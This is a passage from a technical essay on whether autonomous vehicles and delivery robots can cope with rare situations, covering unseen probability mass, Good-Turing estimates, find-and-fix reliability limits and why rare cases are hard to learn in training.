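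Rare classes also score lower because of how the measure works. Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 is a child and a detector labels 1% of adults as children. It will mislabel about ten adults for every real child, so its precision for children will be poor even if it finds them all. Peri found that detectors most often confuse a rare class with the dominant class of the same family, such as a child with an adult. This mistake might matter a lot if a car is designed to treat children as likely to run into the road, but it would matter little if the car brakes for every pedestrian.

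These results support the view that perception systems do worse on rare classes, as Abrecht and colleagues expect. But the results cover only 18 classes that people selected, so they don't show how many other types of situation there are.

### Rare episodes and hard episodes

Xia, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation*, measured rarity and difficulty separately instead of using a fixed list of classes. They collected about 500 hours of video filmed by people walking through 30 cities and cut it into ten-second episodes. Their model plans the next five positions from the first five seconds of an episode and a goal, and the path the person actually took is the correct answer.

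To measure rarity, they recorded which objects appeared in each episode, roughly where and how far away they were, and how the person moved. An episode scored highly if it contained many combinations of these that few other episodes had, and they called the top 5% rare. They called an episode hard if it was among the 3% with the largest average error along the path or the 3% with the largest error at its end. Hard episodes made up 4.92% of the 287,820 episodes.

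They found that 24.18% of the hard episodes were rare and that 14.48% of the rare episodes were hard. A rare episode was therefore about three times as likely to be hard as an episode picked at random (14.48% versus 4.92%), but most episodes in either group did not belong to the other.

The published figures are not quite consistent. The number of episodes that are both rare and hard has to be the same whether we start from the rare episodes or the hard ones, and the two percentages then imply that 8.2% of all episodes were rare, not 5%. Xia and colleagues do not explain the difference. If 5% is right, one of the other figures must be wrong. Depending on which, a rare episode was either still about three times or nearly five times as likely to be hard as an average one.

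The overlap supports the argument about robots only in part. Rarity does raise the chance of a large error, as premise 4 requires. But a company that collected only rare scenes would miss most of the situations that are difficult for its model. The hard groups included crowds in which the walker stops and encounters with scooters or cyclists, which are not unusual in a city. Most rare scenes, like the fire hydrants in the pavement images of Zandi and colleagues, caused the model no special trouble.

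The "hard" episodes are also not necessarily dangerous, since some episodes will always be the worst 3%, however good the model is. On a separate test set, the average error in the hard episodes was about 29 centimetres, compared with 9 centimetres overall. An error of 29 centimetres could put a robot's wheel over a kerb, or it could just slightly change the robot's path past a lamp post. Xia and colleagues also removed clips with stairs, doorways and lifts because these were outside the task, so the data lack some places where a robot might get into trouble.

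### Whether the hazards themselves are heavy-tailed

The frequencies of dangerous situation types, unlike those of objects in a data set, are mostly unmeasured. Koopman, who has done much to spread the idea of a heavy tail in this field, has usually put it cautiously. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), his slides for a NASA workshop, one slide is headed "The Real World: Heavy Tail Distribution(?)"; the question mark is his. The slide before it works through an example that assumes 100,000 equally rare surprises. His blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) says that a heavy tail of surprises "could make it impossible" to rely on simply driving, failing and fixing. In his later essay on edge cases, he writes that they are "expected" to have a heavy tail, and supports this with examples.

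Hazards might not be heavy-tailed even if situations were. Situation type i contributes pᵢqᵢsᵢ to the rate of catastrophic events, and only pᵢ is the frequency of that type. If most rare types are harmless, such as an odd object on the far pavement, hazards could be concentrated in a few types even though situations are spread across many.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, did fit a power law to driving data, but to a different quantity. They trained a network to predict a vehicle's acceleration a fifth of a second ahead, along with the likely spread, and measured how far the real acceleration departed from the prediction. They then fitted this tail to the departures, measured in units of the predicted spread:

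P(departure > x) = (1 + x/a)^(1/k), with k < 0

The fitted law matched data from human drivers and automated vehicles in the United States, Europe and China well. A normal distribution underestimated the chance of a departure beyond five units by a factor of about 70,000 on average. In a simulation of human traffic, departures drawn from a normal distribution caused no crashes in 35.3 million miles, while those drawn from the fitted law caused about 3 crashes per million miles, close to the real rate of about 2.

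This is good evidence against the normal distribution, but weaker evidence for a power law. At one intersection the best fit had a = 82 and k = −0.015, so the tail is (1 + x/82) to the power of about −67. Over the range that matters, this is almost the same as an exponential, and even at ten units the two differ by less than a factor of two. Chen and colleagues also tried the Laplace distribution, which they call heavy-tailed, but its tail is exponential, which is light by the exact definition. We also cannot infer from the size of a sudden braking manoeuvre how many different situations cause one.

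A direct test would use records of disengagements (occasions when a safety driver or the system itself ends automated driving), incidents or near misses. Researchers would sort them into situation types, count how often each type recurs, and compare the counts with several distributions. This would run into two difficulties, even with excellent records.

### Why a sample cannot easily settle the question

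Distributions with different tails can look nearly the same over the range a sample covers. In nuScenes, the most common class has 1,670 times as many objects as the eighteenth. That ratio fits Zipf's law with b = 2.6, but it fits an exponential equally well, with each class having 35% fewer objects than the one before. The counts in between would help to distinguish the two, but 18 points are not many. If both patterns continued to a hundredth class, that class would be roughly 40 trillion times as common under Zipf's law as under the exponential.

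A lognormal is even harder to tell from a power law. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the tail of a power law is a straight line, while the tail of a lognormal bends downwards, but only slightly if the lognormal is wide. For example, a lognormal whose logarithm has mean 0 and standard deviation 3 can be compared with a power law that has the same probability of exceeding 10 and the same probability of exceeding 1,000. In a sample of 100, about six values would be above 100 under the lognormal and about five under the power law, which is too small a difference to tell them apart. A value above 1 million, however, is about 55 times as likely under the power law.

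The list of types might also end. Suppose that a company has sorted 100,000 encounters into types, and that the types follow Zipf's law with b = 1.5, which either continues forever or stops at rank 10 million. If the law continues, about 24 of those encounters belong to types beyond rank 10 million. But the company can't identify them, because about 2,000 types occur just once in the sample, and most of these are merely uncommon. Over its 750 million encounters, the delivery fleet would meet types beyond rank 10 million about 180,000 times if the law continues, and never if it stops.

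The second difficulty is that the answer depends on how finely the analyst divides situations into types. In the model with ten features, 12% of encounters belong to types that occur less than once in 100,000 encounters. If the analyst records only five of those features, the figure for the same encounters is 0.7%. The tail disappears if the only types are "person ahead" and "no person ahead", and it includes everything if the description is fine enough to make every image unique.

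Defining a situation type as a group of situations that a given perception system handles alike solves this problem in principle. But identifying the types then requires testing the system, since a list of objects doesn't reveal them, and the types change whenever the company retrains the system. A model that generalises better treats more situations alike, so it has fewer types and possibly a thinner tail.

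Premise 2 does not depend on a power law. A wide lognormal distribution, or a list that ends after ten billion hazard types, would also leave any real company with rare types it has never recorded. The exact shape matters more for the conclusion's phrase "at any data size". If the list of types is finite, a large enough random sample will almost certainly contain all of them, and any remaining failures must come from types the system has seen but not learned. If the list is infinite, every finite sample misses some types, but with a light tail their total probability soon becomes too small to matter as the sample grows.

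## How much stays unseen after any amount of data

When a data set misses some rare situation types, how often the robots will meet those types matters more than how many there are. The *unseen mass* is the total probability of all situation types missing from the data collected so far, or equivalently, the chance that the next encounter will be of a missing type.

### How fast the unseen mass falls

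Suppose that a company has recorded n independent encounters, and that an encounter is of type i with probability pᵢ. The chance that none of the n encounters is of type i is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, and in that case type i adds pᵢ to the unseen mass. Adding up all the types gives

expected unseen mass = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

The sum falls very fast when the list of types is short. For 100 equally common types, it is 0.99ⁿ after n encounters, which shrinks by a factor of ten with every 230 further encounters. It is 1 in 23,000 after 1,000 encounters and 1 in 540 million after 2,000.

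The types don't have to be equally common for this to work. *The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011) notes that for any finite list the sum is at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ, where p_min is the probability of the rarest type. This limit also falls exponentially, but it can take a long time to become useful. If the rarest type occurs once in a billion encounters, the company needs 2.3 billion encounters to cut the limit to a tenth.

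Under Zipf's law, with pᵢ = C × i^(−b), the fall is much slower. A type with a probability well above 1/n has probably occurred in the data, and a type with a probability well below 1/n probably hasn't. The boundary lies at the rank k for which C × k^(−b) = 1/n, so k = (Cn)^(1/b). The types beyond rank k have a total probability of about C × k^(1−b)/(b − 1). If we substitute the value of k, we find that

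expected unseen mass ∝ n^(−(b−1)/b)

Replacing the original sum with an integral gives the same power of n and the constant needed for the table. To cut the unseen mass tenfold, the company has to multiply its data by 10^(b/(b−1)).

| Types | After 1,000 encounters | After 1 million | After 1 billion | Data needed for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, equally common | 1 in 23,000 | practically zero | practically zero | 230 more encounters |
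| Zipf, b = 2 | 1 in 46 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 46,000 | 100 times as much |
| Zipf, b = 1.5 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 1,100 | 1,000 times as much |
| Zipf, b = 1.25 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 15 | 1 in 58 | 100,000 times as much |

The delivery fleet in the invented example has to respond to a person 750 million times over its life. If b is 1.5 and the company keeps and labels every encounter, about one encounter in 970 will still be of a new type at the end. At 500,000 encounters per working day, that is about 500 new types a day. Most of them may be harmless, and the perception system may handle many of the others correctly. But nobody has a reliable value of b for hazards, and the table shows how much the estimate depends on it.

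Without assuming anything about the shape of the tail, we can say very little about how fast the unseen mass shrinks. Berend and Kontorovich prove that with K types, the expected unseen mass after n encounters is at most K/(en), whatever the types' probabilities. With 10 million types, it would be at most about 1 in 200 after the fleet's 750 million encounters. There is no such bound when the number of types is infinite. For any sequence of targets that falls to zero, however slowly, some distribution keeps the expected unseen mass above the target at every sample size. So a company cannot work out how much data it needs just from knowing that the unseen mass tends to zero.

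### Estimating the unseen mass from a log

A company doesn't know the probabilities pᵢ, but it can estimate the unseen mass without them by counting the examples whose type occurs exactly once and dividing by n. This is the Good-Turing estimate. Alan Turing developed it while working on the Enigma cipher, according to Berend and Kontorovich, and Good published it in 1953.

Here is an invented log of 40 encounters on a pavement:

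| Type of encounter | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Adult walking past | 18 |
| Cyclist | 8 |
| Dog on a lead | 5 |
| Pushchair | 3 |
| Wheelchair | 2 |
| Child on a scooter | 1 |
| Person tying a shoelace | 1 |
| Person carrying a ladder | 1 |
| Person walking backwards | 1 |

Four types occur once, so the estimate is 4/40, or 10%. About one in ten new encounters should be of a type that isn't in the log.

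This works because removing one encounter from the log and checking whether its type occurs among the other 39 is like comparing a new encounter with a log of 39. The type occurs again for 36 of the 40 encounters, but not for the four whose type occurs only once. In symbols, type i occurs exactly once with probability npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). Summing over all types and dividing by n gives Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1), the expected unseen mass after n − 1 examples. The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average for n examples, and the difference shrinks as the log grows.

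The company can't learn from this estimate which types are missing or how dangerous they are. The person with the ladder is in the log, so that type isn't missing. The missing 10% could be people carrying Christmas trees, or could include people lying on the ground.

The method also requires independent encounters. Suppose a second robot passes the same person with the ladder a minute later. The log now has 41 encounters and only three types that occur once, so the estimate falls to 7%, although the company has learned almost nothing new. Fleets that record the same parade or roadworks many times could easily underestimate the unseen mass.

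Even with independent encounters, the estimate is not accurate for every distribution. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that the ratio of the estimate to the true value need not approach 1 without some assumption about the distribution. A power-law tail is enough, according to *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018). A heavy tail improves the estimate because it produces more types that occur once. With b = 1.5 and 100,000 encounters, about 2,000 types occur once, and the random error is a few per cent. If no type in a log occurs exactly once, the estimate is zero, but unseen types may still exist.

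A model may also fail to learn types that occur only once or twice. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to all types with fewer than some minimum number of examples. If a detector needs at least three examples of a type, we can estimate the total probability of types with fewer than three by counting the encounters in the log above whose type occurs at most three times, then dividing by n. That gives (4 + 2 + 3)/40, or 22.5%, which is more than twice the unseen mass and closer to the total probability of edge cases.

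A company that checks the estimate every day and stops collecting data once it looks low enough will tend to stop when the estimate happens to be too low. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks. Their method applies to AI systems such as coding agents and counts only failures, not harmless novelties. A failure can count as unseen if the developer's existing fixes would not prevent it. A failure that breaks a bone counts the same as one that bruises an arm unless the tester defines failure more narrowly. On a set of real coding sessions, the limit was tighter than one based on the Good-Turing estimate and corrected for repeated checks.

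Li and colleagues also point out that nobody can set a useful limit on the unseen probability before seeing any data. For any planned number of tests, some distribution of failures has such a heavy tail that almost all of the probability would still be unseen after those tests.

### Finding failures and fixing them

The calculation so far concerns data that a company collects before or during operation. In find-and-fix development, the company operates a system, waits for a failure, corrects it and repeats. Suppose that situation type i causes failures at an average rate of rᵢ per mile. After T miles, the chance that it hasn't yet caused one is e^(−rᵢT), and in that case it still contributes rᵢ to the failure rate. The expected residual failure rate is therefore

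Σ rᵢ × e^(−rᵢT)

This has nearly the same form as the expected unseen mass, with rates in place of probabilities. It assumes that engineers notice every failure, that each fix works the first time without affecting anything else, and that the world stays the same.

Koopman used an example in his 2018 slides to show how much depends on the number of types of surprise. A car has one unsafe "surprise" per million miles on average, and its developer tests it for a billion miles. The surprises come from 100 equally rare types in one version and 100,000 in the other.

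| | 100 types | 100,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of a given type | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Expected occurrences of each type in testing | 10 | 0.01 |
| Types found and fixed | practically all | 995, or about 1% |
| Miles between surprises after testing | most likely no surprises left | 1.01 million |

With 100 types, the chance of missing any given type is e^(−10), or 1 in 22,000. With 100,000 types, it is e^(−0.01), or 99%, so 99% of the original failure rate remains, even though the engineers make about ten times as many repairs as they would with 100 types.

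Early in the test, the two cars' results would look almost identical. Each car would have about ten surprises in its first 10 million miles, nearly all of different types. The developer would need more testing to notice that surprises were becoming rarer for one car but not the other.

Koopman calls this the "heavy tail testing ceiling", although neither version of the example strictly has a heavy tail, because both lists are finite and all the types are equally rare. A very long list is enough to produce the effect. The ceiling is only a practical limit. With 100,000 types, the developer could still reduce the rate by a factor of ten, but it would take 230 billion miles of testing.

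*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes the same problem for the method in ISO 21448, a specification for hazards that can arise even when no part has broken. Developers look for events that trigger unsafe behaviour, correct the behaviour and add the events to a catalogue. If these events have a heavy tail, finding enough of the unknown ones may cost too much, even if everything known about the catalogued hazards suggests that the car is safe enough.

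### A limit on the residual rate

Someone who knows how many faults a system has can put a limit on its residual failure rate without knowing how rare each fault is. A single fault contributes r × e^(−rT). The derivative with respect to r is (1 − rT) × e^(−rT), which is zero when r = 1/T, and there the contribution reaches its maximum of 1/(eT). For N faults, then,

residual failure rate ≤ N/(eT)

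Testing for a time T has probably exposed any fault that occurs much more often than once in T, and a fault that occurs much less often adds little to the failure rate. The faults that add most to the rate are those that occur about once in T. Bishop and Bloomfield published this result for ordinary software in 1996, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*.

For Koopman's car with 100 types, the upper limit on the rate of surprises after a billion miles is one per 27 million miles, and the expected rate is far lower. With 100,000 types, the limit is one per 27,000 miles, which is no help because it is higher than the rate before testing. The limit drops below that original rate only after 37 billion miles. Bishop and Bloomfield also consider an extreme case with infinitely many, infinitely rare faults, in which no amount of testing and correction improves the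 system. If the rates instead follow an endless Zipf's law, the residual rate falls, but only in proportion to T^(−(b−1)/b), the same power as for the unseen mass.

The limit was compared with several failure records. In an experiment with three versions of a program, which had 31 distinct faults between them, most of the times between failures were longer than the minimum implied by the limit. One was much shorter, because of a fault that a correction had introduced. In a record from telephone exchanges, the average time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the minimum. It dropped again after extensive use, apparently because new exchanges with different settings and patterns of use triggered new faults. A robot company that expands to a new city should probably expect a similar drop.

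Bishop and Bloomfield think that the limit overstates the failure rate of most real software by less than a factor of ten. For example, if the faults' rates were spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the limit would be about four times too high. Their later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, derives a less pessimistic limit for faults whose rates follow a roughly lognormal distribution. They argue that the structure of programs can produce this distribution.

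The limit also weakens, to dN/(eT), if engineers need to see a fault cause d failures before they can correct it. This may apply to a perception system, where the cause of a failure is often hard to find among millions of parameters.

### Faults that occur once in thousands of years

Real software contains faults that very rarely cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, report data that Adams published in 1984 on some large software systems. About a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. Observing rates this low requires combining the records of many machines.

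Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls Adams's data set tiny, but also one of the few public ones with usage information. That information exists because IBM charged customers by machine usage. Most fault records don't show how much the software was used, so they can't provide failure rates. Adams's data also cover only hand-written software, and the faults of a trained perception model could have a different distribution.

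A fault that occurs once in 5,000 years of operation hardly matters for a single machine. But the delivery fleet's 150 million hours add up to about 17,000 years, so the fleet would trigger such a fault about three times. A thousand such faults in its software would cause roughly 3,400 failures if none were corrected.

Littlewood and Strigini also give figures from the testing of a command and control system, using a statistical model to estimate the average time to the next failure. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, but the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units. Zipf's law with b = 2 would give a similar result. That isn't much evidence for Zipf's law, since the figures come from one program and one model, but Littlewood and Strigini say they have consistently seen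 the same diminishing returns in their own work.

They explain that engineers tend to find the faults that occur most often first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and correcting each one brings a smaller improvement.

### When new types keep appearing

The analysis so far assumes a fixed list of types, but new types appear as streets change. Electric scooters were once a new type, and so were delivery robots. A simple model illustrates how this affects find-and-fix development. Its rates are invented, so its results are not estimates for any real fleet.

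Suppose that new situation types that the robot would handle dangerously appear at a rate of v per year. The robot encounters each of them at a rate of r per year, and each disappears from the world at a rate of m per year. The company fixes a type as soon as the robot has encountered it once. For a given new type, either the first encounter or the disappearance comes first, and the chance that it is the encounter is r/(r + m). Once the process has settled down, the rate of first encounters is therefore

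v × r/(r + m)

This rate does not depend on how long the robot has operated. After the early years, the company fixes old types of failure only as fast as the robot encounters new ones.

Suppose that F robots share everything they find. Together they encounter each type at a rate of Fr, so the fleet's rate of first encounters is v × Fr/(Fr + m), or v × r/(Fr + m) per robot. The table assumes that 50 new types appear each year (v = 50), that each lasts five years on average (m = 0.2), and that a single robot would encounter each type once in 1,000 years (r = 0.001).

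| Robots | First encounters per year, whole fleet | First encounters per year, each robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 17 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 49 | 0.005 |
| 1 million | 50 | 0.00005 |

With sharing, a robot in the fleet of 10,000 is the first to encounter a new type about once in 200 years, compared with once in four years for a robot working alone. The fleet's total number of first encounters still rises towards 50 a year as the fleet grows, because a larger fleet also encounters types that would otherwise have disappeared before any robot met them. Without sharing, the 10,000 robots would together have about 2,500 encounters a year with types new to them.

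The risk that remains can still be low enough to accept. If one in 1,000 first encounters ends in a catastrophic event, the fleet of 10,000 robots would have one in about 20 years.

The model also leaves out the time repairs take. If a fix takes a month to reach the robots, a fleet of 10,000 will on average encounter each new type of failure nearly once more before the fix arrives. A fleet of a million will encounter it about 83 more times. For a very large fleet, the speed of repair can therefore matter much more than the first encounter.

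### What the calculations establish

In a fixed world, the expected unseen mass tends to zero as the data grow, but with at least two types it is positive for any finite amount of data. The actual unseen mass is also always positive if the list of types is infinite. If the list is finite, the actual unseen mass becomes exactly zero once every type has occurred, but the company might not know when that happens because it doesn't know how long the list is.

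Li and colleagues prove a similar result for failures. As testing continues, the chance that the next test reveals an unseen failure never rises, and it tends to zero if the system's possible outputs can be numbered one, two, three and so on. Otherwise, it may never approach zero, for example if every slight difference in brightness counts as a new type of failure.

In a changing world, new types that the robot handles dangerously may keep appearing. If they do, and they last long enough for the robot to meet them, the rate of first encounters with such types settles above zero. More recordings of the old world do not lower that rate. If a system handled every new type correctly, v would be 0 and the rate would have no positive floor.

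The robot may handle unseen types safely, so the unseen mass does not prove that catastrophic failures remain. It is only an upper limit on the rate of catastrophic events in unseen types. If the unseen mass is 1 in 1,000 and one in a million encounters with unseen types ends in a catastrophic event, unseen types cause one such event per billion encounters overall.

### Whether fixing one failure at a time can be enough

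Some people conclude that iterative improvement cannot handle a long tail at all. If most of the danger comes from an enormous number of rare types of failure, each repair removes only a tiny part of it. Complex systems can have that many types because their parts interact. A system with 100 parts, for instance, has about 1.2 billion groups of six. If many failures require a particular combination of six parts, engineers could fix thousands of them and barely change the failure rate, whatever the size of each accident.

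There is good reason to expect early progress from testing, because a large number of possible failures can still have a small total probability. Engineers may have many fairly ordinary mistakes to fix before the rarest combinations matter, such as a car mistaking a woman pushing a bicycle for a woman riding one. But this doesn't mean the progress will continue. Suppose that half of the surprises in Koopman's example come from 100 types and the other half from 100,000. After a billion miles of testing, the developer has fixed nearly all of the 100 types, and the average distance between surprises has doubled to 2 million miles. Further testing will bring very little improvement for a long time.

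Large technology companies can release very complex software and fix bugs as they come up because most of those bugs don't injure anyone. They only need to find enough bugs for the product to be useful. This weakens another objection, that a robot company could do the same and aim for an acceptable failure rate. Engineers who need very reliable software generally also use other methods, such as formal proofs and tests designed to break the system. Koopman makes a similar comparison with aviation, which learned from crashes in its early days but could not have reached its present level of safety by waiting for each crash before fixing a problem.

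Developers can also look for problems before they cause failures. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, Koopman accepts that engineers can infer whole classes of unusual situations from observed road data and that this will help. He adds that cars will need a way to detect unfamiliar situations.

The most important assumption is that each repair fixes only one type. Retraining a perception model on one failure may also improve how it handles related situations. Suppose Koopman's 100,000 types fall into groups, and finding one member of a group lets the developer fix the whole group. With groups of ten, the average distance between surprises after a billion miles is 1.1 million miles instead of 1.01 million. With groups of 100, it is 2.7 million. With groups of 1,000, there are only 100 groups, each causing a surprise once in 100 million miles on average, so the developer will probably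 find and fix them all.

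## Why a rare case in the training set may still not be learned

The find-and-fix calculations assume that engineers can repair a type of failure once the robot has encountered it. In hand-written software, a repair may mean correcting one line of code. To repair a trained perception model, engineers usually add recordings of the situation to the training set and retrain, but the new model may still fail in that situation. Premise 4 allows for this by including types that the system has seen but not learned.

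### The small weight of a rare failure

Training minimises the average loss, so each situation counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, an essay for the driving-technology company Mobileye, give the example of a motorcyclist who has fallen and is lying in the road. If this situation has probability p, then

average loss = (1 − p) × loss elsewhere + p × loss on the fallen motorcyclist

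Even if the system fails on the motorcyclist every time, the failure adds only about p to the average. The average distance between failures may also be long. Suppose one car fails at random in one encounter in ten million, and another fails every time it meets a fallen motorcyclist but never otherwise. If one encounter in ten million involves a fallen motorcyclist, the two cars have the same failure rate, even though the first would almost certainly handle the motorcyclist safely.

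A model can still learn a case that has a small weight. If it can fit all its examples at once, it reaches the lowest possible loss only by getting the motorcyclist right too, however small p is. But the adjustments that would correct this failure come rarely, so training may end before the failure is corrected.

The model may also have to get one situation wrong to get another right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it cannot distinguish a fallen rider from a bin bag at 60 metres, and that bags are 100 times as common. If both mistakes carry the same penalty, the model minimises its average loss by classifying every such shape as a bag, and more data in the same proportions will not change that. If engineers made a missed person count 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the model would minimise its loss by classifying every such shape as a person, and the car would brake for 100 bags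 for every rider.

### The curse of rarity

Training adjusts the model's values θ in many small steps. Each step uses a batch of examples to compute a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change θ. The batch is a sample, so its gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient for all driving. A batch without a fallen motorcyclist contains almost no information about how to recognise one.

Liu and Feng, in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), call this problem the curse of rarity. They divide events into normal ones and rare, safety-critical ones with probability p. They then compare two ways of estimating the gradient from n examples. One averages the contributions of all n, and the other sets the contributions of normal events to zero before averaging. Their theorem rests on two assumptions:

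1. The contributions of normal events cancel out on average.
2. The typical squared size of a contribution is the same for normal and rare events.

Under the first assumption, both estimates have the same mean, μ. Let Y be the contribution of one example to one component of the gradient. By the second assumption, setting the normal contributions to zero reduces the mean square from E[Y²] to p × E[Y²]. The variance per example is then

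p × E[Y²] − μ² ≤ p × (E[Y²] − μ²)

so the ordinary estimate has at least 1/p times the variance of the other. For a one-in-a-million event, that is a factor of at least a million. (Liu and Feng write that the variance can grow exponentially with rarity, but they define rarity as the negative logarithm of p.)

An earlier version of the paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022), adds that the average gradient is very small, which makes the signal-to-noise ratio even worse. As a rough estimate, if the rare event has probability p and each example contributes a gradient of size about g, the signal from the rare event is pg and the noise in an average of n examples is about g/√n. The signal exceeds the noise only when n is greater than 1/p², which is a trillion examples for a one-in-a-million event. If normal examples contributed nothing, the noise would be about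 g√(p/n), and a million examples would be enough, of which about one would be the rare event.

The two assumptions are hard to satisfy at the same time. Early in training, contributions of all kinds may be similar in size, as Liu and Feng point out, but the normal ones do not cancel out, because the model still has to learn from them. Later they may cancel out, but by then the model gets most normal examples right, and an example it gets right with high confidence contributes almost nothing, so it adds little noise. Liu and Feng say that neither assumption has to hold exactly. Their result is most convincing when normal examples continue to push the model strongly in conflicting directions after it has learned all it can from them.

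Liu and Feng also argue that the problem does not depend on the distribution having a long tail. A single rare type of dangerous event is enough to cause it, so it could remain even if premise 2 were false. If there were only a few dangerous types, though, engineers could collect more examples of each. According to Liu and Feng, methods for rebalancing training data usually cope with common classes up to about 1,000 times as frequent as rare ones, whereas in safety-critical driving the ratio often exceeds a million. It is also hard to decide which recordings to treat as safety-critical, because the model needs near misses in which the car did the right thing as well as crashes.

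### Signal, noise and the number of examples needed

Normal examples keep pushing the network's weights in conflicting directions when they have more than one correct answer. *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) analyses this situation in a small neural network with one hidden layer. Nine in ten of its training examples are of one common type with two equally good answers, as when a driver could merge left or right. The label gives only one of these answers, chosen by a coin flip. The rest are of many rare types, each with a single fixed answer, and the frequencies of these types follow Zipf's law. Every example is a list of d numbers, and the network trains on one example at a time.

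To learn a rare type, the network has to move one particular quantity in the right direction. The argument has four steps:

1. In T training steps, a type with probability p appears about pT times. Each appearance pushes the quantity the same way, so the signal is about pT.
2. The common examples push it at random, up or down. Because their direction is mostly unrelated to the rare type, each push has a size of only about 1/√d. Random pushes partly cancel, and after T steps they add up to about √(T/d).
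3. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore about pT/√(T/d), or p√(Td).
4. The network learns the type reliably only if this ratio is at least about 1, which requires T to be at least about 1/(dp²).

With d = 1,000 and p = 1 in a million, the network needs about a billion examples, 1,000 of them of the rare type. If the type is ten times rarer, it needs 100 billion examples, 10,000 of them of the rare type. So a rarer type takes longer to appear and also has to appear more times. But if p is above 1/d, the ratio passes 1 by the time the type has appeared once, and the noise is not a major obstacle.

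Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua then work out how fast the overall error falls. Suppose that the network has learned all the types up to rank i. The types it hasn't learned have a total probability ε, which is proportional to i^(1−b), and the type at rank i has a probability proportional to i^(−b), or ε^(b/(b−1)). Substituting this for p in step 4 gives

T ∝ 1/(d × ε^(2b/(b−1))), and so, for a fixed d, ε ∝ T^(−(b−1)/(2b))

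The exponent, (b − 1)/(2b), is 1/4 for b = 2 and 1/10 for b = 1.25. Each is half the corresponding exponent for the unseen mass, so the factor by which the data must grow for a given proportional improvement is squared.

| b | Unseen mass falls as | Data for a tenfold cut | Unlearned mass falls as | Data for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | n^(−1/2) | 100 times | T^(−1/4) | 10,000 times |
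| 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 1,000 times | T^(−1/6) | 1 million times |
| 1.25 | n^(−1/5) | 100,000 times | T^(−1/10) | 10 billion times |

### How far the derivation applies

Mobileye published the essay as an opinion piece, alongside a second piece promoting the company's own remedy, a tool that searches for types of failure and gathers more examples of them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua report no experiment with the small network. They conjecture that the problem is worse in deep networks, but do not show it.

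The derivation also has a gap, because the essay doesn't rule out that the random pushes would stop if training came close to a network that gives the right answers. In the correct network that the appendix specifies, the hidden units for rare types are off when a common example arrives, and a unit of this kind isn't adjusted while it is off.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe the result as an information-theoretic limit. That description seems too strong, because each rare type in their example has a fixed answer, so a program that stored every example could return the answer after one example of that type. The difficulty comes from the training method, and engineers can change that method or the mix of examples.

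The noise comes entirely from ambiguous labels, which are common when a model learns to drive by imitating people. Perception labels such as "pedestrian" usually have one correct answer, although annotators make mistakes and disagree about distant objects or the edges of a box. If the labels were random for 1% of examples, T would need to be about 0.01/(dp²). In the example with d = 1,000, the network would then need about 10 million examples instead of a billion, including about 10 of the rare type. The derivation is therefore a stronger warning about end-to-end driving models than about object detectors with carefully checked labels.

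As evidence that learning really is this slow, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cite language models. They attribute exponents below 0.1 to the "Chinchilla law" and note that b = 1.25 gives exactly 0.1. But the attribution appears to be wrong. Chinchilla is a language model that Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) described in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. For a model with N adjustable values, trained on D pieces of text, they fitted

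loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

An earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020), reports smaller exponents, 0.076 for model size and 0.095 for data. One reason is probably that its formulas have no constant like the 1.69, which stands for loss that no amount of data can remove.

The two exponents imply very different data requirements for a large improvement. With an exponent of 0.1, a hundredfold cut in loss requires 10²⁰ times as much data, as the essay calculates. With 0.28, a hundredfold cut in the part of the loss that depends on data requires about 14 million times as much, which is still far too much for most companies. But the agreement with b = 1.25 is weak evidence for the theory, because the formula can produce any exponent below 1/2 with a suitable b (about 2.3 for an exponent of 0.28). Both papers measured how well models predict text,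 not how often they make dangerous mistakes.

### When one example has to be enough

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), Vitaly Feldman proved that when data is long-tailed, an algorithm may have to memorise examples of types that occur only once in the training set to get close to the best possible accuracy. He counts an example as memorised if the algorithm is much more likely to predict its label correctly when trained with it than without it.

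In the simplest version of his model, the algorithm cannot infer the label of one type from the labels of others. For a training set of n examples, Feldman showed that

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁W₁ + τ₂W₂ + …

where W₁ is the expected number of types that occur once in the training set and that the trained model still gets wrong, and τ₁ is the average probability of a type that has occurred exactly once. W₂ and τ₂ are the same quantities for types that occur twice, and so on. If the distribution has a long tail, τ₁ is roughly of the order of 1/n, so ignoring single examples has a real cost.

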